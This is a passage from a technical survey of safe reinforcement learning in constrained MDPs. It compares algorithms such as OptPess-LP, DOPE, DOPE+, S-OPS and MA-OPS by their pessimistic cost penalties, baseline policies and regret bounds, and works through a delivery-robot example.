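where r̂ is an optimistic estimate of the reward, ĉ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost and p̃ is a single transition model. Until the agent has enough data for this program to have a solution, it runs the baseline.

The planner uses one model and adds a penalty to each cost, large enough to cover the difference between that model and the true one. The penalty depends only on the data, so the program remains linear. Leaving the costs unchanged and imposing the budget in the worst plausible model would make the program nonlinear, because an occupancy measure describes one policy in one model, and the best model for reward is often a poor one for checking the budget. For example, a crash that ends the task adds to the cost and loses later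 reward, so the best model for reward has few crashes and the worst model for cost has many.

This reduces what the delivery robot earns. Suppose again that the short route's scrape probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the robot knows everything else. The penalty is then 0.6, which OptCMDP-bonus subtracted from the cost of a short trip. The planner now adds it, so the estimated cost becomes 1.1 scrapes. The robot can use the short route with a total probability of only 0.25/1.1 = 0.23. It uses all these trips for urgent parcels and earns 0.45, half of the 0.9 that the best policy earns.

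This robot is simple enough to plan for the worst model directly. It would then count 0.6 scrapes per short trip and earn 0.82, so most of the loss comes from the size of the penalty. The gap narrows as data accumulate:

| Half-width | Reward, planning for the worst model | Reward, penalty in the estimated model | Reward, penalty and optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.817 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
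| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.881 | 0.803 | 0.817 |
| 0.01 | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.855 |

The last column anticipates DOPE, which lets the planner choose the model as well.

### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave the first algorithm with both zero violation and regret of order √K when the transition model is unknown. OptPess-LP plans in the estimated model p̄, so its program is the small one with SAH variables. It uses the same confidence radius for rewards, costs and every transition probability:

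w = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ)

and n is the number of visits to the state-action pair at that step. The estimates are

- cost: ĉ = c̄ + (1 + HS)·w
- reward: r̂ = r̄ + (1 + HS)·(1 + 4H/m)·w.

If all the intervals hold, every policy that the program allows is safe. The argument is the same one that showed OptCMDP-bonus never underestimates reward, applied to cost. The observed average cost at each step is too low by at most w, and errors in the S transition probabilities can lower the expected continuation cost by at most HS·w. The penalty covers both errors, so the true cost never exceeds the planned cost, which is at most α.

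Before each episode, the agent computes the pessimistic cost of the baseline. If this is at least α − m/2, it runs the baseline and records the data; otherwise it solves the program. The test depends only on the uncertainty along the baseline's own path, so the baseline can pass even if it never visits large parts of the environment. Once it passes, policies close to it pass too, and the agent can start to deviate from it.

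### Where the factor 1/m comes from

The best policy π⋆ may fail the pessimistic test, so the usual argument that the planner could have chosen it no longer works. Liu and colleagues replace it with a compromise. Suppose the pessimistic estimate puts the cost of π⋆ at most x above its true cost. A mixture that follows π⋆ with probability γ and the baseline otherwise has a pessimistic cost of at most

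γ·(α + x) + (1 − γ)·(α − m/2),

which equals α when γ = m/(m + 2x). Some ordinary policy has the same average occupancy measure as this mixture, so the program can choose it. It keeps a fraction γ of π⋆'s reward. The loss is at most H·(1 − γ), which is less than 2Hx/m.

The reward bonus must make up for this loss to keep the planned reward at least V⋆. Since x is at most about twice the total penalty along π⋆'s path, the bonus must be about 4H/m times the penalty, which is the factor in r̂. A small baseline margin therefore requires large bonuses, which determine the regret. For the delivery robot, H/m is 12.

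Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty after n visits is HS/√n. The sum of 1/√n over all visits is of order √(SAH²K), as for OptCMDP. Multiplying these by H/m gives the main term of OptPess-LP's regret:

(H/m) · HS · √(SAH²K) = H³√(S³AK)/m.

The large bonus also helps the agent explore under a tight constraint. The program allocates its pessimistic budget to the actions with the most planned reward per unit of planned cost. When an action has hardly any data, the bonus dominates its planned reward and the penalty dominates its planned cost, so this ratio approaches 1 + 4H/m. A familiar action with moderate reward has a lower ratio, so the program allocates part of the budget to the unfamiliar one.

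The pessimistic budget can still allow very little exploration. Suppose the robot uses OptPess-LP's penalty for the short route, with S = 5, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and pools its data from both kinds of parcel. The penalty is then about 72/√n. At first the robot takes the short route about once in 290 episodes, and it makes fewer than 300 short trips in 10,000 episodes, while the best policy would make 5,000. The robot needs about 100,000 episodes to reach half the best reward, even though it knows everything except one scrape probability.

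### DOPE

Bura and colleagues designed DOPE, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, to counter this excessive caution. DOPE uses the Bernstein half-widths β for transitions and the Hoeffding half-widths β' for rewards and costs, both familiar from OptCMDP. Its estimates are

- cost: ĉₕ(s,a) = c̄ₕ(s,a) + β'ₕ(s,a) + H · Σₛ' βₕ(s,a,s')
- reward: r̂ₕ(s,a) = r̄ₕ(s,a) + (H/m) · ( 3β'ₕ(s,a) + H · Σₛ' βₕ(s,a,s') ).

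The planner also chooses p̃ from the confidence set, so it solves OptCMDP's extended program with these estimates in place of the optimistic ones. "Doubly" refers to the two sources of optimism, the reward bonus and the choice of model.

Choosing the model makes the safety argument harder, because the planner may pick one that underestimates the cost. Each probability in that model can be off by up to 2β, since the chosen and true probabilities may lie at opposite ends of the interval. A penalty of H·Σβ is still enough. Both distributions sum to one, so the chosen model can raise the probability of some next states only by lowering that of others. The total probability moved is at most Σβ, which changes the expected continuation cost by at most H·Σβ. For the delivery robot, the planner assumes a scrape probability of 0.4 and adds the penalty of 0.6. The cost of a short trip is then 1.0 instead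 of 1.1, and the reward rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number K₀ of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/m². After that, with high probability, the baseline and the true model together satisfy the program's constraints in every episode. DOPE's regret is of order H³S√(AK)/m, a factor of √S better than OptPess-LP's.

Narrower intervals seem to account for this improvement, although Bura and colleagues present double optimism as the key to it. OptPess-LP allows an error of w for each of S next states, or S/√n in total, while the Bernstein half-widths add up to about √(S/n). By the calculation above, using those half-widths in OptPess-LP's smaller program would give the same main term. In the robot example, too, choosing the model adds only a little reward. It also takes more computation, because the extended program has S times as many variables.

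### DOPE+

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in the proof about the baseline phase. That proof assumes that the penalty never increases, so that the baseline remains feasible once it has become feasible. But a Bernstein half-width can increase. If a next state has not occurred in 100 visits, its estimated probability is zero and its half-width, for a logarithm of 17, is 0.79. If it occurs on the next visit, the estimated variance becomes positive and the half-width rises to about 0.87. Yu and colleagues replace the sum of the half-widths by an upper bound that falls with every visit:

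ε = 2√(S·L/n) + 14·S·L/(3n), where L = ln(HSAK/δ)

and n is one less than the number of visits. This repairs the proof, but the penalty no longer benefits from transitions that are nearly deterministic. OptPess-LP doesn't have the problem, because it tests the baseline before each episode and its proof counts the failed tests directly.

Their algorithm, DOPE+, then reduces the penalty. DOPE multiplies the transition error by H because the continuation cost could vary by as much as H at any step, but it can't vary that much at every step. Yu and colleagues use the law of total variance, as *Learning with Safety Constraints* does, to show that the variances of the continuation cost at the individual steps have an expected sum of at most 2H² instead of H³. For H = 100, the typical variation per step is at most about √(2H) ≈ 14, not 100.

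The penalty has to hold for any policy the planner might choose, so it cannot use the variance of one particular policy. Its main term is 8√H·ε, where the repaired DOPE would have 2H·ε. It also has terms that fall like 1/n, and a term 4S√(HA/K) that doesn't depend on n but is small when K is large. The reward bonus again contains the penalty multiplied by H/m, and regret falls to order H^2.5·S√(AK)/m.

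The three algorithms compare as follows, with the examples for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and m = 1 and without constants or logarithms:

| Algorithm | Penalty after n visits | Main regret term | Example | Baseline episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | HS/√n | H³√(S³AK)/m | 63,000√K | H⁴S³A/min(m, m²) | 40 million |
| DOPE | H√(S/n) | H³S√(AK)/m | 20,000√K | H⁴S²A/m² | 4 million |
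| DOPE+ | √(HS/n) | H^2.5·S√(AK)/m | 6,300√K | H³S²A/m² | 400,000 |

OptCMDP's bound for the same problem is 2,000√K, with no baseline phase. The terms that don't grow with K differ even more. DOPE's proof leaves a term of order S⁴H⁹A/m², or 40 trillion in the example, while DOPE+ has H⁵S³A/m², or 400 million. If m is proportional to H, the regret of DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of the lower bound for problems without constraints, so its dependence on H is the best possible. For short tasks, the penalty improves less than the formulas suggest, because 8√H is less than 2H only when H is above 16, and less than the factor H that DOPE needs only when H is above 64.

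### Tests on small problems

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and, where it applied, AlwaysSafe, averaging over 20 runs. They used three problems:

| Problem | Objective | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states in a circle | earn more by staying in higher-numbered states | 6 | 3 stays |
| Media streaming | keep a buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty | 10 | 5 uses of the fast service |
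| Inventory | maximise a week's revenue with room for 6 items | 7 | normalised cost of 3.5 |

In the three-state problem, the agent can move to the next state, which has no reward or cost, or stay, which has a reward of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the state, and a cost of 1. An agent that starts in state 1 does best to move twice, stay three times in state 3 and then move on, for a total reward of 9. The problem makes sense only if the values 1, 2 and 3 are rewards, as in Yu and colleagues' version. The paper describes them as costs to minimise, but then always moving would be optimal and the budget would be irrelevant.

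DOPE and OptPess-LP received the same baselines, each the optimal policy for a much smaller budget. The paper's main text gives the baseline's cost as 0.2 of the true budget, but the appendix gives 0.1 for some problems. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then flattened towards √K. OptPess-LP's regret took much longer to flatten on the three-state problem and was still growing linearly when the runs ended on the streaming and inventory problems. Bura and colleagues found that OptPess-LP kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Both variants of AlwaysSafe, tested only on the three-state problem, also had roughly linear regret. None of the safe algorithms exceeded the budget. OptCMDP learned fastest but exceeded the budget substantially. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret only slightly.

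The formulas explain much of the difference on the three-state problem. Its transitions are deterministic, so the Bernstein half-widths shrink like 1/n, while OptPess-LP's radius shrinks like 1/√n. Suppose the logarithms are about 20, and the baseline has a cost of 0.6 and takes the same path in every episode. OptPess-LP then runs the baseline for about 180,000 episodes before its test allows any other policy, while DOPE's condition for a feasible program holds after about 7,000. Part of DOPE's advantage here is specific to predictable environments, and DOPE would lose that part with the repaired penalty.

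Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a version of the three-state problem with random transitions, using H = 30 steps and 200,000 episodes. The cautious action has zero reward and zero cost, and leaves the agent in the same state with probability 0.8. The costly action has a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the state, and a cost of 1, and moves the agent to a different state with probability 0.8. The budget is 18, and the baseline is a random policy with expected cost below 15. Over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget.

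This evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison starts only once each program has become feasible, so it leaves out the regret from running the baseline. The experiment must also have used smaller penalties than the theorem does, and the safety proof does not cover those. With the theorem's penalties, the main term 8√H·ε would be about 1.6 per step, or 48 over an episode, even if all 200,000 episodes had visited the same combinations of step, state and action, so no policy could fit a budget of 18.

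### Large state spaces and unknown budgets

The linear programs in all three algorithms grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for linear CMDPs with d known features. It treats a single constraint and assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs but not the transitions.

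The agent estimates future rewards and costs by regression and clips them to their possible range. As with OptCMDP-bonus, clipping rules out a linear program, and here it also rules out the standard Lagrangian argument. The algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, searches instead within a family of randomised policies:

πₕ(a|s) ∝ exp( (Q_r(s,a) + Q_b(s,a) − λ·Q_c(s,a)) / κ ).

Q_r is an optimistic estimate of future reward, Q_b is a bonus that compensates for pessimism, and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of future cost. The temperature κ is small. A larger λ makes the policy more careful by penalizing cost more heavily.

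1. If the policy with λ = 0 fits the budget according to its pessimistic cost, the agent runs it.
2. If even the policy with the largest permitted λ doesn't fit, the agent runs the baseline.
3. Otherwise, the agent uses bisection to find a λ near the point where the policy just fits, and runs the policy on the safe side.

The policies are randomised and change continuously with λ, so the search can find one that uses nearly all of the pessimistic budget. A small change in λ can change the planned cost by up to about (KH)^H times as much, but each bisection step halves the interval being searched, so only about H·log₂(KH) steps are needed, or 233 for H = 10 and a million episodes.

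The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/m, and the agent runs the baseline in about d³H⁴/m² episodes, up to logarithms. Neither bound depends on S. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, using one feature per state-action pair gives d = 40 and makes the main regret term about 16,000 times that of DOPE+. The result is useful only when there are far fewer features than states. Kitamura and colleagues also list as an open question whether a safe algorithm can avoid the factor 1/m in front of √K, although the lower bound of √K divided by the slack, mentioned earlier for a related setting, suggests that it can't.

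In some applications the budget is unknown. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads, where weather and local rules affect what counts as safe. In their model, the agent receives a noisy observation of a threshold each time it takes an action in a state, and it averages the observations in a window of recent episodes. The window covers a fixed fraction of all episodes so far, so it grows over time but still drops old data. The agent can plan with the upper or lower end of the resulting confidence interval.

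SPOT is a dual method whose regret and signed violation are both of order √K. Using the more cautious threshold reduces both violations and reward, but SPOT doesn't guarantee safety in each episode. An algorithm like DOPE could in principle plan with the lowest plausible budget, but it would need a baseline that is safe under the true budget, and enough observations to confirm that the baseline is safe before deviating from it.

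### How strong is the baseline assumption?

The baseline's expected cost is easier to obtain than a safe baseline. Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound below α is enough, and that the agent can find one by running the baseline and averaging the observed costs. It stops when the average is clearly below the budget, and the resulting bound leaves at least half the true margin. Their estimate of the number of episodes, 16·ln(2K/δ)/(H·m²), is too small because an episode's total cost can vary by as much as H. Accounting for this variation raises the estimate to about 8H²·ln(2K/δ)/m². With H = 10, m = 1, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, that is about 14,000 episodes, far fewer than the 400,000 in DOPE+'s baseline phase. The agent stays within budget during these episodes if the baseline is safe.

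It is harder to be sure that the baseline is within budget. A factory that has run the same controller for years has good evidence about its cost, and a delivery robot may have a slow route that is obviously harmless. Safety in a simulator or on last year's roads is much weaker evidence, and none of the three algorithms can detect that its baseline is over budget before running it. The size of the margin m also matters, because halving it doubles the main term of the regret bound and quadruples the length of DOPE+'s baseline phase.

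If the agent knows only that some policy has cost at most α − m, but not which one, it can use OptPess-PrimalDual, a dual method from Liu and colleagues. The method tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks like 1/√k and handles the tightened constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. Regret is still of order H³√(S³AK)/m, and the total signed violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. That constant is of order H⁵S³A/m², or 400 million in the example, as much as an agent could overspend in 40 million episodes. A designer who cannot tolerate early overspending therefore still needs a baseline.

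## When rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes

All the algorithms so far use past rewards to predict future ones, which makes sense only if mean rewards stay the same. A delivery robot's earnings may depend on prices that change daily, or on a competitor who undercuts it wherever it earns most. In an adversarial MDP, we make no statistical assumption about rewards. An adversary picks a new reward function rₖ for every episode k and can base it on everything the learner has done so far. The transition model stays fixed and unknown to the learner.

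The learner chooses πₖ before it sees rₖ, so it can't hope to match the best policy for each episode. Regret instead compares it with the best single policy in hindsight:

regret = max over π of Σₖ ( V(π; rₖ) − V(πₖ; rₖ) ).

If there is a budget, the maximum covers only policies that respect it.

### Why replanning from scratch fails

Suppose a robot chooses between an east and a west route in each of K episodes. In episode 1, east gives a reward of 0.5 and west gives 0. After that, west gives 1 in even episodes, east gives 1 in odd ones, and the other route gives 0. A learner that always takes the route with the higher total reward so far goes east in episode 2, west in episode 3 and so on, and gets no reward in any of these episodes. Its total reward is at most 0.5, while always taking the same route gives about K/2.

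When a linear program maximises past reward, its solution typically lies at a corner of the feasible region, and a small change in the reward totals can move it to a distant corner. Any rule that chooses a route deterministically fails in the worst case, because an adversary who can predict the route can place reward only on another.

A learner can avoid this by changing its policy gradually. Suppose it takes each route with probability proportional to exp(η × the route's total past reward), with η = 0.01. The two routes' totals never differ by more than 0.5, so both probabilities stay within about 0.001 of one half. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner earns about 12 less than the best route, instead of 5,000 less.

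Only signed regret makes sense here. Over K episodes, the best fixed route earns 1 and 0 alternately, while the gradual learner earns about 0.5 in each episode. The learner does almost as well overall, but its positive-part regret grows like K/4 because the episodes where it earns more than the fixed route don't offset those where it earns less.

### UC-O-REPS: small steps through the plausible plans

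Rosenberg and Mansour apply the same idea to extended occupancy measures in their algorithm UC-O-REPS. They assume that the learner sees the whole function rₖ after episode k, including the rewards of actions it didn't take. The next plan is

zₖ₊₁ = the z in the plausible set that maximises η · Σ z·rₖ − D(z‖zₖ),

where D(z‖z') = Σ ( z·ln(z/z') − z + z' ) is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far z is from z'. The first term favours actions that paid well in the last episode, and the second keeps the new plan close to the old one. This is online mirror descent, and it takes two steps:

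1. Multiply each entry zₖ(s,a,s') by exp(η·rₖ(s,a)).
2. Project the result onto the plausible set, by finding the member of the set with the smallest divergence from it.

The plausible set is the feasible set of OptCMDP's linear program, without the budget constraint and with an L1 limit on the transition errors. Its constraints are linear but the divergence is not, so the projection is a convex program rather than a linear one. Rosenberg and Mansour use Lagrange multipliers to turn it into a minimisation whose only constraints are that some variables are non-negative. The solution gives zₖ₊₁ in closed form, as zₖ times an exponential factor, normalised at each step of the episode. The minimisation still involves on the order of S²AH multipliers, and the learner must solve it after every episode, because the rewards change even when the confidence set does not.

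The regret has two parts. One comes from running πₖ in the true model instead of the model it was planned for. As for OptCMDP, this adds up to order S√(AH⁴K). The other comes from not knowing the rewards in advance. Let z⋆ be the extended occupancy measure of the best fixed policy in the true model. If the confidence sets hold, z⋆ lies in every plausible set, so projecting onto the set cannot increase the divergence from z⋆. The reward that plan zₖ loses to z⋆ in episode k is then at most

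( D(z⋆‖zₖ) − D(z⋆‖zₖ₊₁) ) / η + ηH.

A plan that loses a lot of reward therefore moves a long way towards z⋆. When we add these bounds, the intermediate divergences cancel. The first plan spreads probability evenly, so its divergence is at most H·ln(S²A). The total is at most H·ln(S²A)/η + ηHK, and the best choice of η gives 2H√(K·ln(S²A)).

With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this second part is about 49√K, while the first is 2,000√K before constants and logarithms. Unpredictable rewards thus add little to the regret from learning the transitions. The method also handles other concave objectives, such as the smallest of several expected rewards, by replacing rₖ with a gradient.

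### UOB-REPS: when the learner sees only the rewards it collects

The learner usually observes rewards only for the actions it takes, which is called bandit feedback. The usual way to estimate all the rewards is to divide each observed reward by the probability of observing it and to record zero for the rest. These estimates are correct on average, but the probability of visiting a state depends on the unknown transitions. In later work, Rosenberg and Mansour used the planned probability instead, but it can be too high or too low, and their regret bound rose to order K^(3/4).

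Jin and colleagues restored √K with UOB-REPS. They work with losses ℓ = 1 − r and estimate the loss of a visited pair by

ℓ̂ₖ(s,a) = ℓₖ(s,a) / (uₖ(s,a) + γ),

with an estimate of zero for pairs the learner didn't visit. Here γ is a small constant, and uₖ(s,a) is the upper occupancy bound, the highest probability of visiting the pair under πₖ in any plausible model. Suppose the policy visits a pair with probability 0.5, the data allow at most 0.6, and the loss is 0.9. Ignoring γ, the estimate is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.75. Underestimating losses is a form of optimism, because it makes poorly understood parts of the environment look better than they are. Underestimating rewards would have the opposite effect.

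The learner computes u for a state-action pair by running extended value iteration with the policy fixed and a reward of 1 for reaching the state, then multiplying the result by the policy's probability of taking the action there. It needs u only for the H pairs it has just visited.

The estimated losses then take the place of the true ones in the mirror-descent step. The regret proof adds up four errors:

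- The planned occupancy measure differs from the true one.
- The estimates understate the losses of the learner's own policy.
- Mirror descent takes time to adapt to the estimated losses.
- The estimates may overstate the losses of the best fixed policy.

The first two errors are of order S√(AH⁴K), and the others are smaller. Bounding the second requires the narrower Bernstein intervals, since u may use a different model for each state. The fourth is small because the estimates are biased downwards. The total has the same order as with full information.

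This works only if the transitions stay fixed. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order min(K, √(2ᴴK)) when the transitions also change arbitrarily and the learner sees only the rewards it collects. For H = 40, the factor √(2ᴴ) is about a million. Their variant of UOB-REPS tolerates limited changes in the transitions. Its regret is of order √K + C, where C is the deviation of the transitions from some fixed model, summed over steps and episodes.

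### Budgets with changing rewards

Suppose each episode also has costs with fixed but unknown means, such as the robot's scrapes. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* adds one linear constraint per budget to the projection in UOB-REPS, using the lowest plausible costs. The best fixed policy within budget remains in the set being projected onto, so the regret proof still applies. The resulting algorithm, SV-OPS, has regret and positive-part violation of order S√(AH⁴K), like OptCMDP, and doesn't need slack in the constraints. It also exceeds the budgets for the same reason as OptCMDP.

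Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), from the same paper, avoids overspending with the help of a baseline policy of known cost α − m. It keeps the optimistic policy but doesn't always run it:

1. Find the optimistic policy by mirror descent, as SV-OPS does.
2. Compute an upper bound w on its cost, by multiplying the highest plausible cost of each state-action pair by its upper occupancy bound and adding up the results. Cap w at H.
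3. If w is at most α, run the optimistic policy. Otherwise draw at random, and run the baseline for the whole episode with probability

λ = (w − α) / (w − baseline cost) = (w − α) / (w − α + m).

With several budgets, λ is the largest of these values. Before the draw, the expected cost is at most λ(α − m) + (1 − λ)w, which equals α.

Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the scrape probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that mirror descent has reached OptCMDP's optimistic plan. The plan makes 0.625 short trips per episode, so its worst-case expected number of scrapes is w = 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375. The baseline always takes the long route and causes no scrapes, so the robot runs it with probability λ = (0.375 − 0.25)/0.375 = 1/3. The true expected number of scrapes is then 2/3 × 0.3125 = 0.208, and the expected reward is 2/3 × 1.025 = 0.683.

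This is more than the 0.50 that DOPE's penalty allows, but less than the 0.817 from planning directly for the worst model. S-OPS and the worst-case planner make the same number of short trips, about 0.417 per episode. The worst-case planner uses nearly all of them for urgent parcels, while S-OPS's random draw cuts urgent and ordinary trips by the same proportion.

S-OPS is "safe in every episode" only on average over this draw. In two episodes out of three, the robot runs a policy with 0.3125 expected scrapes, which is over budget. DOPE and OptPess-LP never run such a policy. This robot could instead choose the route at random for each parcel, sending two thirds of urgent parcels and a quarter of ordinary ones by the short route. That single policy gives the same averages and is always within budget. In longer tasks, the equivalent policy depends on the true transition probabilities, so the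 learner can't compute it exactly.

### Why the baseline costs only 1/m

In return, S-OPS can explore from the first episode. Before any data arrive, w = H = 3, and the robot runs the optimistic policy one time in 12. DOPE runs only its baseline for the first K₀ episodes.

The original analysis gave a regret bound proportional to √K/min(m, m²). Zuo and Stradi improved this to H³S√(AK)/m, plus a term of order H⁴S³A/m that grows at most logarithmically with K. The main term matches DOPE's, although DOPE assumes fixed mean rewards.

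Each run of the baseline loses at most H, so the baseline adds at most H·Σλₖ to the regret. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

λ·m = (1 − λ)·(w − α).

The right side is the apparent excess over the budget, multiplied by the probability of running the optimistic policy. Because the optimistic plan fits the budget at the lowest plausible costs, the excess is at most the uncertainty about its cost. The learner reduces this uncertainty whenever it runs the policy, so the weighted excesses add up to order S√(AH⁴K), and multiplying by H/m gives the main term. The earlier proof dropped the weight 1 − λ and later used the bound 1 − λ ≥ m/H, which introduced another factor of H/m.

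### MA-OPS: looking for a better baseline first

A known baseline may leave much less slack than the safest policy would. For example, the robot's owner may have always sent urgent parcels by the short route and ordinary ones by the long route. This causes 0.2 scrapes and leaves a slack of m = 0.05, whereas always taking the long route would leave ζ = 0.25. With less slack and the same w, λ rises from 1/3 to 5/7, so the robot tries the optimistic policy less than half as often.

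Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS, short for Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search, spends its first episodes looking for a baseline with more slack:

1. Solve a linear program for the policy and plausible model that leave the most slack at the lowest plausible costs. With high probability, this slack is an upper bound on ζ.
2. If m is at least half this upper bound, keep the original baseline and stop.
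3. Otherwise compute the least slack that the new policy could leave in any plausible model. If this is at least half the upper bound, make the policy the new baseline and stop.
4. Otherwise run the new policy, mixed with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule, until one run of it has produced new data. Then start again.

The search ends with a baseline whose slack is at least ζ/2, and every episode stays within budget before the draw. S-OPS then runs with this baseline for the remaining episodes.

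To see how long the search takes, consider the gap between the upper and lower bounds on slack. While the search continues, this gap exceeds ζ/2. But over N runs of the new policies, the gaps add up to at most about C√N, where C = H²S√A. So N is at most of order C²/ζ². The mixing rule requires about (gap)/m baseline episodes for each of these runs, which adds at most C√N/m, or C²/(mζ). The whole search therefore takes on the order of H⁴S²A/(mζ) episodes. Adding the regret of S-OPS with the new baseline gives a total of order

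H³S√(AK)/ζ + H⁵S³A/(mζ).

The original margin now affects only a term that doesn't grow with K. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, if ζ = 1 and m = 0.1, the bound for MA-OPS falls below the bound for S-OPS after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement therefore matters mainly for very long runs.

More slack doesn't always mean more reward, either. With the owner's original baseline, the robot would earn 5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 1.025 = 0.864, more than the 0.683 it earns by mixing with the long route. The theory counts every baseline episode as a possible loss of H, which is reasonable when an adversary can make any baseline earn little, but too pessimistic when we know the existing baseline earns well.

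### Why no safe algorithm can do better

Zuo and Stradi also prove that every algorithm that stays within budget has regret of at least order √K/ζ + 1/(mζ) on some problem, provided that m ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8 and K ≥ 1/(mζ). MA-OPS is thus optimal in its dependence on K, m and ζ, up to logarithmic factors. The problems used in the proof have one state, one step and three actions.

The first term comes from comparing two problems that differ in the cost of the most rewarding action. In one problem it costs exactly α, and in the other it costs about 1/√K more. K observations are too few to tell them apart reliably. To stay safe in the second problem, the learner has to offset the excess by playing less rewarding actions with probability about (1/√K)/ζ. It does the same in the first problem, where this is unnecessary, and loses about √K/ζ over K episodes.

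In the example for the second term, two actions have higher rewards than the baseline. One leaves slack ζ and the other exceeds the budget by a larger amount of the same order, but the learner doesn't know which one is unsafe. A policy that is safe whichever it is can give the two actions a total probability of only about m/ζ, since the baseline's slack m has to cover the possible excess. Each observation of either action provides information of order ζ², which averages to order mζ per episode. The learner therefore needs about 1/(mζ) episodes to tell the actions apart, and until then it mostly plays the low-reward baseline.

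These results partly answer the question Kitamura and colleagues left open, whether safe algorithms can avoid the factor 1/m in front of √K. In problems with finitely many states, safe algorithms can replace 1/m with 1/ζ but can't remove the dependence on slack entirely.

A learner with no baseline can use CV-OPS, the third algorithm in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. CV-OPS runs two learning algorithms against each other, one choosing policies to reduce violation and the other choosing which constraint to focus on. Once the observed slack clearly exceeds the estimation error, S-OPS takes a random mixture of the policies tried so far as its baseline. The search takes on the order of 1/ζ⁴ episodes and can exceed the budget.

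| Algorithm | Baseline needed | Positive-part violation | Regret in terms of K, m and ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | no | √K | √K |
| CV-OPS | no | 1/ζ⁴ | √K/min(ζ, ζ²) + 1/ζ⁴ |
| S-OPS | yes | none | √K/m |
| MA-OPS | yes | none | √K/ζ + 1/(mζ) |

### When the constraints change as well

If an adversary also sets the costs, the learner can no longer determine what is safe by averaging past costs. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can then, in general, keep both regret and violation below order K. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) specifies that this holds when the benchmark only has to meet the constraints on average over all episodes.

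A small example shows the difficulty. A robot can take a shortcut for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0, and its average cost may not exceed 0.5. In the first half of the run, the shortcut costs 1 and waiting costs 0. In the second half, either both actions cost 0 or both cost 0.5. If both cost 0, always taking the shortcut meets the budget on average, so a learner with low regret must have taken it almost every time in the first half. But if both cost 0.5, that learner can't offset its earlier costs, and its average cost is about 0.75. The two cases are indistinguishable during the first half.

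One response is to guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, combine mirror-descent-style updates over plausible occupancy measures with Lagrange multipliers for the constraints. "Best of both worlds" means that the same algorithm works for fixed and adversarial constraints without advance information about which applies. With fixed mean costs and enough slack, regret and signed violation are of order √K. With adversarial costs, signed violation still grows more slowly than K, and the learner earns at least a fraction ζ/(ζ + H) of the best reward, apart from terms that also grow more slowly than K. Here ζ is the slack that a single policy can keep in every episode.

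This fraction comes from a policy that follows the benchmark with probability ζ/(ζ + H) and the safest policy otherwise. The benchmark exceeds the budget by at most H in any episode, and the safest policy leaves slack ζ, so the mixture never exceeds the budget. A learner that can compete with every policy that is safe in all episodes therefore earns at least this fraction of the benchmark's reward.

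For the robot, with ζ = 0.25 and H = 3, the fraction is only 1/13. Germano and colleagues also assume that ζ is at least H√(20I)/K^(1/8), which for the robot requires at least about 7 × 10¹³ episodes. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a reward guarantee of the same order when the learner sees only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) uses the optimistic set of SV-OPS but estimates costs with a weighted average instead of a plain one. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, weights all observations of a state-action pair equally as long as total violation stays within the range that chance can explain. If violation grows beyond that range, WC-OPS gives recent observations more weight so that the estimates follow the changing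 costs. Total violation is of order √K for both stochastic and adversarial costs, even without slack. When mean costs are fixed, the same bound also holds for the positive-part total.

Under adversarial costs, WC-OPS achieves at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward achievable without constraints, again up to a term of order √K. The margin ρ is stricter than ζ because the safest policy must leave that much slack in every state-action pair it visits, not just over the whole episode.

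The other response is to change the benchmark. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) compares the learner only with policies that stay within budget in every episode. In the shortcut example, this rules out always taking the shortcut. The best remaining policy takes it half the time, and a learner can match that policy without knowing what happens in the second half. The paper's dual method has regret and positive-part violation of order √K, even when the constraints leave no slack. It also works in large state spaces with known linear features, where the previous best rate was K^(3/4). However, the learner must see the full reward and cost functions after each episode. The benchmark is weak when costs vary a lot, because a single policy must then stay within budget even in the worst episode.

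## Tasks that never reset: long-run average reward and cost

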